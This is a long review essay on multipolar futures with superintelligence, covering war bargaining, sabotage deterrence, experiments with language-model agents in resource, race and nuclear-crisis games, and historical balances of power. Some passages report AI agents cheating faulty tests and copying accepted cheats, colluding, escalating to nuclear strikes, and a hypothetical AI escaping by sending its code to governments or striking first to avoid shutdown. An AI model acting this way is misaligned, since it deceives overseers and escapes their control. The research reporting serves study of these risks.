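Fearon's other possible cause of war is a prize that the rivals cannot divide, such as a holy site. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the rivals could usually draw lots, or one could take the prize and compensate the other. The income from a superintelligence is easy to divide, though control over it may not be. If A and B drew lots for control, the loser would have to trust the winner's promises, which brings back the commitment problem.

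The likelihood of such a war depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, because even superintelligence might be unable to disable a rival's nuclear weapons reliably. Fearon similarly argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that in that case the winner of the race would not rule the world.

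Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would start a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be extraordinary. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much.

### Promises that outlast a shift in power

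B could avoid the war in the example if it could guarantee A another 31. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might give rivals such a guarantee by showing that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Penalties that are large by today's standards may mean little to a country that later becomes far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because the possibility of dominance corrupts the existing ones. Damage to its reputation also matters much less to a country that nobody can punish any more.

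Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make aggression difficult or impossible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. Rivals would have to verify this, as they would with an AI-enforced treaty.

The guarantee might not have to be perfect or permanent. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance, and one that expects to catch up in ten years needs the guarantee to last only about that long.

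### Threats made too early

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause a war. Suppose two equal powers dispute resources worth 100, and each would again lose 10 in a war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. But if A irreversibly programs its AI to fight unless it gets 59, B is better off accepting the remaining 41 than fighting. B has the same incentive to commit first. If each commits before learning of the other's threat, their demands add up to 118 and they have to fight.

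In the "commitment races" problem, each side has a reason to commit before it knows enough to judge whether the commitment is wise. If war reduces each side's expected payoff by 40 instead of 10, fighting is worth only 10 to each, and the first to commit can demand 89. Making war more destructive therefore discourages a preventive attack but increases the reward for an early threat.

AI systems might be able to make such commitments within seconds. A head start of a few minutes could then decide a division of resources that lasted as long as the AIs enforcing it. The powers could try to ban threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be acceptable to everyone or remain stable.

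### AIs that side with one another

In Thompson's model, people lose their means of escape if the AIs collude, because several AIs that agree on how much to take act like a monopolist. The AIs may not need a secret plan to collude. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating.

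Trivedi and colleagues mostly worry about AIs that cooperate too little. Developers usually train AI in an environment that does not react to it. In an imagined example, booking systems make fake reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job, but hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty. Rival AIs could therefore fail to protect people either by cooperating against them or by competing in ways that harm everyone.

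Rivalry between states may also help a hostile AI find allies. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. In the three-power example, C might accept such an offer if it expected A and B to leave it behind.

People and AIs could also face a commitment problem. People may fear that an AI will soon be too strong to stop, while the AI may expect people to shut it down. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. If two AIs were closely matched, however, human support might decide which of them won, so both would have a reason to offer people good terms, at least until the contest was over.

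### Deterrence by sabotage

If the main danger is a rival's superintelligence, disabling the project may be less destructive than going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate it. The methods range from cyberattacks and tampering with models to physically destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

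In the bargaining example, suppose A could stop B's project at a cost of 5. A's chance of winning a war would stay at 70 percent, and the two could go back to dividing the resources peacefully. If B expected the sabotage, it might never start the project. Both powers would survive, and neither would become dominant through AI.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works by stopping the dangerous project beforehand, so it can succeed even if the sabotaged state never learns who was responsible. The paper accepts that sabotage could escalate but argues that a race for superintelligence would carry that risk anyway.

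Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with China as the power making the threat. It gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps hold.

| Step | Delaney's estimate (%) | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70 | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
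| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60 | China may fear escalation or hope to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in hardened data centres |

Together, these figures give a probability of about 25 percent that such threats or attacks would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The figures are personal judgements, and if each were 10 percentage points higher, the result would be about 39 percent.

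In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated AI research could quickly widen a small lead. They propose treating fully automated research as a clear sign of danger that would justify sabotage.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that the plan as proposed would be effective or stable. The plan would need a stage of progress that rivals could detect in time to interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja report MIRI's concern that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but say that most projections allow months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the plan's supporters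 underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country that stops its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research, and that its refusal to allow inspections would warn its rivals.

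Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore requires each country to leave its most important AI project partly exposed. Delaney says supporters of MAIM might favour policies such as remote data centres and cybersecurity that falls short of the strongest available. But weaker security also makes the AI easier to steal.

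A third power complicates this further. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In the three-power example, C could attack both leaders' projects even if A and B trusted each other's inspections. Or B and C might both want to stop A, but each might wait for the other to take the risk.

Supporters of deterrence through threats of sabotage do not expect it to last indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to prevent a dangerous race "for some years" until states can move to a system that is easier to verify. Delaney leaves open whether it could last for years or decades, and thinks this depends crucially on whether inspections can rule out a secret project. If it had a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century.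 Threats of sabotage alone could not plausibly hold the balance for millions of years, but they might keep the world multipolar long enough for the powers to negotiate something more durable, such as the AI-enforced treaties that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

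## Experiments and role-play: how AI agents and people behave in races for resources

Bargaining models mostly assume that rivals work out what is in their interest and act on it. Researchers have begun to test how players actually behave when they share a resource, race to develop AI or face a nuclear crisis. Most of the players are AI agents, here meaning language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that a program repeatedly prompts for their next move. One long series of games used human players instead.

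### Living off a shared stock

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent secretly chooses its catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can fish indefinitely if each takes 10 tons a month, but if each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

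Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs each on the lake and on two similar problems about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for twelve months in only 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, and most models never did. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk. When a single newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's successful runs fell from 8 to 5.

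Those models are now obsolete, and much of their trouble came from failing to predict the effects of their own catches. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses the same kind of lake to test whether agents can bind themselves with laws. Five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each law that passes runs automatically every round from then on, which makes the game a simplified version of an AI-enforced treaty. Eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played each version five times, with and without the power to make laws.

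When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of communities that could make laws lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of those that couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, one in 40 communities that could make laws succeeded, and none of the others did.

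The agents could see that removing a member would save the rest, and they often proposed it. But they passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals whose preview named who would be removed. Rehm then took one such law and varied its timing. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55 percent when the removal would come later. Starting with 100 units in the treasury also helped, and 11 of 40 communities survived the shortage, ten of them with all five members.

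If states behave similarly, they will find it easier to accept binding limits while they are rich and do not yet know who will lose from them. That would support MacAskill's proposal to agree on limits in space early. It would also mean that powers may sign terms without considering who would be harmed.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a failure similar to the one in GovSim, but involving electricity. Four agents, each trying to keep its own supply running, drew a shared reserve below the level that could have sustained all four.

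### Competition for compute and customers

Agents can waste a scarce resource even when none of them is greedy. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one computing job and a choice of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained before the deadline. The first server had just recovered from a failure and could handle six jobs, and the second could handle two. The agents saw a record showing that the first server was working again.

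When the nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also knew how such recoveries work, they all chose the first server in all 24 runs. Each run completed six jobs and left the second server idle, although a split of seven and two would have completed eight. An agent that joined the other eight at the first server had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at the second. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. Agents running on two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out better when each received a different number, even without instructions on how to use it.

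These agents competed for places on a server and were not trying to dominate one another. The result is still relevant to a world in which rival governments rely on copies of one AI, because copies given the same evidence may all go for the same prize at once. Using different models would not necessarily prevent this. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that diversity among models makes overload worse when resources are scarce. In that study, whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the capacity available per agent.

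In a simulated market that *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reviews, AI agents imitated one another and also tried to stand out. Success led to more success, in a winner-takes-all pattern, while product quality improved. *AI Agent Economics* (2026), however, reports that agents with no means of production transferred nothing of substance to one another, although they talked and managed public goods together.

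### Races to develop AI

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play an AI race much like the formal ones. In each round, a company either develops safely and moves one step, or develops unsafely, moves one and a half steps and earns a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end wins 100, but it may lose everything. The probability of that loss is the share of rounds in which the company chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

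Under these rules, a player can benefit from taking a small risk. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses safely. One unsafe choice wins the player the whole prize instead of half, at a 10 percent risk. Choosing unsafely in all nine rounds raises the risk to 90 percent without increasing the prize.

Pham and colleagues compared seven models with 340 records of people playing the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People also varied far more than copies of one model did, and they responded mainly to what their rival had just done. GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models to the level of risk. The danger of a race between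 AI-advised powers might therefore depend heavily on which models they used.

In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, whereas in many of the formal models they do. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent of choices) than when it led (20 percent), as people tend to. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, it took more risks when it led (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent).

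It is unclear whether all such players understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. These errors show that a model can make a sensible-looking move without correctly tracking the state of the race. They do not discredit the results for the seven models compared with people, because Qwen was not one of them.

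### How cheating spreads between agents

In the selection arguments, a ruthless practice spreads because those who adopt it displace the rest. Among AI agents, it can also spread by example, and much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents wrote code for problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

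The figures below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7 |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4 |
| Saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94 |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it and nearly always rejected it | 34 |

A single accepted cheat in the team's record raised cheating by the older GPT-4.1 from 9 to 86 percent. The increase came partly from the record suggesting that cheating was allowed and partly from it showing agents a method that worked. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

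Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. By the fourth round after the first cheat, 30 percent of agents were cheating where planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent where they posted warnings.

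The cheating habit spread more readily than it lasted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again when the same conversation moved on to a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure dropped to 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results give some support to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's recommendation that a lasting institution often reset its AI workers to a tested state.

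Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Susceptibility therefore depends on the model, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats much more often than a GPT model did. The experiments suggest that if one rival power violated a treaty and went unpunished, violations could spread among the AI systems meant to uphold it. Vaid tested only programming problems, so this is an extrapolation.

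### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations. The agents could choose actions ranging from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models tested tended to escalate, and arms races developed quickly even from neutral starting conditions. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

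In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 329 turns in all. On every turn, each leader announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one.

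At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Leaders reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. No model ever picked any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It mostly held back in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline.

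A deadline makes defeat final, much as a belief in lock-in would, so the result fits the prediction that powers take greater risks when they think a loser will get no second chance. This support is weak because the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

Payne also built much of the conflict into the game. The leaders fought over territory, and their briefings gave them personalities, such as a reputation for being unpredictable. Some briefings also warned that the opportunity might not come again. Because every game had to produce a winner, the results cannot show how often rivals would settle into a lasting balance.

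In one game between copies of the same model, two Claude leaders used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. In another, two GPT-5.2 leaders played all 40 turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear threats, although one of them slowly lost ground. These are single games, but they suggest that giving rivals the same AI doesn't guarantee peace or war.

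Some of these tendencies also appear in games without weapons. Payne describes an earlier tournament, run with a colleague in 2025, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents.

### People as presidents and chief executives

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people compete to build "radically transformative AI", roughly what others call AGI. One team plays the United States, another plays China, and at least two more play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours.

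Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included students, think tanks, insurers and four groups from AI companies. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain, and the players acting as China's leaders were usually Western.

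The games often ended with several powers remaining, because several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Occasionally, a team gained a decisive advantage through cyberattacks before anyone had built such AI. The companies usually sided with their own governments, and the contest narrowed to two blocs.

In many games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that losing states frequently started conflicts to keep an adversary from locking in its dominance and values, even when the leader had taken great care over safety. The researchers came to see guaranteed autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome.

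Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew the dangers well.

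The frequency of endings with several winners is weak evidence about the real world, because the game's design encourages them. It starts with at least four strong teams, which all move at once. The facilitator can also announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, after which any team may use it. Players also often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future.

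The rules also make several winners more dangerous than one. Each team that deploys advanced AI rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80 percent with one winner, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three. In reality, the risks may not be independent, and a rival's safe AI might help to contain an unsafe one.

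Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly write "often" or "in a few games" instead of giving counts. Three of them designed and ran the game, then reported what they remembered, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account is therefore most useful as a list of things informed people do under pressure, such as stealing a rival's AI or breaking a hasty deal.

### From twelve rounds to many centuries

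A success rate over a short game can make an arrangement look more durable than it is. In Rehm's simulation, 75 percent of the communities with laws and plenty of fish went twelve rounds without anyone starving. If their risk of failure stayed the same in every round, only about 9 percent would last 100 rounds and practically none would last 1,000. Twelve rounds are too few to tell whether the risk would instead fall as laws accumulated or rise as agents found loopholes.

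A short game can also make shares look permanent when they are only changing slowly. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a Nepalese town where 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices for up to 26 weeks. Most such studies stop after one or two weeks. Over two weeks, the distribution of wealth barely changed, with a correlation of 0.964 between the start and the end. If every fortnight brought the same amount of independent change, the correlation would fall to 0.62 after 26 weeks and 0.15 after two years.

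The apparent stability also arose because the agents barely spent their money. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and hundreds of steps later the agents still held 96.7 percent of it. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome they measured, so a result about one generation of AI may not hold for the next. This matters more for competing powers that have to keep upgrading their AI than for the kind of institution Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, which would keep its original AI.

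Short games can show that agents are unstable more easily than they can show that agents are stable. A treaty meant to last for centuries needs enforcers that keep following its rules in situations they have never met. An experiment lasting minutes can reveal a situation in which they stop. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, but they did cheat after being shown one example of cheating that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all of Vaid's tests, but passing shows only that a model is stable in the situations tested.

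## Historical evidence: how long leads, balances and partitions have lasted

The longest simulations cover weeks or months, but written history records nearly 5,000 years of states competing, in which powers have balanced one another, pulled ahead and divided up territory. None of these arrangements lasted long enough to count as lock-in, but some lasted much longer than others, and the reasons they lasted may still apply in a world with AI.

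### Whether balances of power hold

Many political scientists have regarded a balance among several powers as normal. In their theory, if one state threatens to dominate, the others ally against it or build up their own strength. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory on other times and places. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

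Kaufman and colleagues treat states as one system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. They count a state as balancing only if it acts to check the strongest power. A small kingdom that joins an expanding empire to defeat a local rival does the opposite. In the cases they studied, they report, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

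The eight cases include some of history's most famous conquerors, so they are a poor guide to how often balances fail in general. Longer records are more mixed. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, judged the distribution of power in East Asia at 25-year intervals and found that several kinds of stable period followed one another, with none of them the norm. Wilkinson (2002), in *The Polarity Structure of the Central World System/Civilization, 1500-700 BC*, reports that the Near Eastern system mostly had either several great powers or a single one that could not command the rest.

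*Power and Size* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2017) used codings like these to study five systems going back to 2700 BC. Over the long run, the largest states tended to grow, but power did not tend to become more concentrated. All of this evidence rests on one scholar's reading of battles and diplomacy, and on rough estimates of territory. Still, it gives little support to the idea that competition naturally settles into either balance or domination.

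Early China shows that a balance of power is not necessarily permanent just because it has lasted for centuries. Wilkinson rates the Zhou kings as dominant in the Yellow River region from 1025 BC until about 850 BC. Their hold on their vassals then weakened, invaders captured their capital in 771 BC, and by 722 BC about 170 states occupied the former Zhou lands. A system of rival states, usually with several great powers, lasted for about five centuries, though the stronger states absorbed the weaker ones throughout. Around 370 BC, the region had gone about 400 years without a dominant power, but in 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals.

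The number of powers can also stay the same while much else changes. *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System in the Eighth Century* (Wilkinson, 2022) lists the Arab Empire, Byzantium and Bulgaria as the three great powers of the Mediterranean and Near East in both 700 and 710. In between, the Arabs took Byzantine strongholds and expanded into Central Asia. Justinian II, a deposed Byzantine emperor, recovered his throne in 705 with troops he had raised in Bulgaria, and in return gave its ruler a district in Thrace and the title of Caesar. Three years later he attacked Bulgaria to get the district back, and lost. By 800 the system had more than three great powers.

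Threatened states do not reliably combine against an aspiring conqueror. One reason, according to Kaufman and colleagues, is that they are tempted to leave resistance to others, and the conqueror can encourage this by offering some of them a share of the gains for staying out. Threatened states may also disagree about which power is the main danger. A coalition that does bring down a dominant power can make it easier for another to take its place.

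Past balances of power had some help that may be missing in future. Russia and the United States entered the European system from its margins and opposed states that might have dominated it. Earth has no outside regions left from which new powers could enter, although AI systems with their own goals might play a similar part. The difficulty of governing distant provinces also limited empires. Kaufman and colleagues expect empires to grow larger and more stable as administration and communications improve, and AI officials could improve both. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, help preserve balances, because a state that is losing a war can now destroy the winner's cities, which no state in the eight case studies could do.

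Scholars disagree about how much of balance-of-power theory is correct. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concludes in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that its stronger versions fail, though a weak version might hold. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* argues that the theory was never universal, so the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is not surprising. Chan, in *Looking for Balance*, thinks that how a state uses its power matters more than how much it has. Napoleon's France alarmed its neighbours, while Bismarck's Germany reassured them. A country that outgrew the rest of the world peacefully, as Davidson imagines, might therefore meet less resistance than one that relied on conquest.

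### How long technological leads last

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson cites Britain as the precedent for a rapid rise. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold, but the gain did not last. Britain made more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 but about a seventh by 1913, when the United States made nearly a third. Its share of total output has fallen from about 8 percent in 1900 to 2 or 3 percent today.

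Much of this decline was other countries catching up, which Britain had tried to slow. Until the 1820s, the law barred skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad, and restrictions on exporting machinery lasted until 1843. These controls often failed. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789, and was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island. Kaufman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Gilpin's observation that a dominant state's military and economic techniques tend to spread to others.

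This supports Davidson's worry that copying would undo a lead. But Britain's economy grew by at most a few percent a year, so its rivals could take decades to copy its technology and still catch up. The precedent is much weaker evidence about a leader whose technology changes faster than foreign engineers can learn it.

Britain also used its lead to gain territory. By 1920 its empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, but most of it broke up within the next 50 years. Kaufman and colleagues report an argument that other countries' acceptance of a right to national self-determination, alongside nationalism in the colonies, was critical in ending Europe's colonial empires. Military strength alone would not have predicted how quickly the empires ended.

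The American nuclear monopoly was much shorter. It began in 1945 and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while only one side had the weapon. The American government did not try to stop the Soviet programme by force, for several reasons:

- It had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and they might not have been enough to defeat so large a country.
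- The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.
- Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home, and many would have considered an unprovoked nuclear attack monstrous.
- Officials thought they had more time. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date.

The United States tried to negotiate instead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would make itself vulnerable by relying on the other's promise, which is another example of the commitment problem. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists built a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist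 on the American project.

In the bargaining model, a power that expects a rival to overtake it will still hold back if war would do it enough harm, or if it doubts that the shift is coming. Both conditions seem to have applied in the 1940s, but they might not apply to AI. If a superintelligence could disarm rivals without bloodshed, its owner would avoid much of the harm that deterred the United States. A four-year lead might also matter far more, because AI could help design better AI and run factories, which a stock of bombs could not. The 1940s show that one leading power let a temporary and potentially enormous advantage lapse, but a single case cannot show that leading powers will usually be restrained.

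### What outlives a partition

The Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) divided much of the world between Spain and Portugal before either knew what was in it. New lands east of a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands would go to Portugal, and those west of it to Spain. France, England and the Netherlands ignored the line and founded their own colonies, and Portuguese settlers pushed far past it into the interior of South America. In 1750 Spain and Portugal agreed to replace the line with a border that mostly followed occupation. That treaty soon collapsed, but Brazil kept most of the land. By 1826 Spain and Portugal had both lost all their colonies on the South American mainland.

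The Tordesillas line did not hold, and Spain and Portugal lost their South American colonies, yet more than 200 million Brazilians speak Portuguese while most of their neighbours speak Spanish. This is closer to MacAskill's path dependence than to the survival of any regime. Which power arrived first made a lasting difference, but after three centuries neither government could control that difference or profit from it.

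Africa's colonial borders have outlasted the empires that drew them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for new claims along the African coast, and by 1914 they held about nine tenths of the continent. Germany lost its colonies in the First World War, and most African colonies became independent between the 1950s and the 1970s. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would respect the borders they had at independence, and few have changed since. Eritrea separated from Ethiopia in 1993, largely along the boundary of the old Italian colony, and South Sudan separated from Sudan in 2011.

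No dominant power enforces these borders. They have probably lasted partly because most governments had more to fear than to gain from trying to redraw them, since almost any government could have lost territory too. A division of resources among AI powers might last for the same reason, even if everyone considered it arbitrary or unjust. But sixty years is a short time to judge by, and the African governments made their agreement when none of them was rapidly outgrowing the others.

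Neither partition is a close match for space. People already lived in Africa and the Americas, and their resistance, along with revolts by settlers' descendants, did much to end colonial rule. A power that settled uninhabited star systems with loyal AI might never face a revolt, so its holdings could last longer than colonies did, provided that rivals could not seize them.

### Why states have not lasted

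In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four reasons why past governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. They argue that none of these need matter as much in future. Part of their argument assumes a world government or a dominant coalition, so the argument has to change if several powers remain.

Of the causes that have brought down or changed past regimes, foreign intervention is the one that remains in a multipolar world. Invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without fighting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies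 abroad. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Defence dominance would prevent invasion, but C could still change because its citizens envied life in B or because its rulers feared what A was building. C's government might use AI to reduce that envy, by controlling what people learned about the outside world or shaping what they wanted, but A's weapons would be harder to ignore.

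AI could remove ageing and death as causes of change whether there was one power or several, but it is less clear how much difference this would make. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's statistical analysis suggests that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule from roughly 12 years to only about 16. Dictators usually lose power to the people around them before old age can remove them.

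The two findings are compatible, because deaths in office may be fairly rare and still matter greatly when they happen, as Stalin's and Mao's did. An average can also hide the cases that matter most for lock-in. If one ageless dictator in a hundred ruled for 1,000 years, that would add about ten years to the average, but no such ruler could appear in historical data, since everyone in it was mortal. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup considers three explanations, including longer lives and better strategies for keeping power.

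New technology has also changed which values succeed, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant coalition could escape such changes even before technological maturity, because no invention would favour a powerless faction's values enough for that faction to win. Closely matched rivals lack this protection, and AI might expose them to more such changes by speeding up invention.

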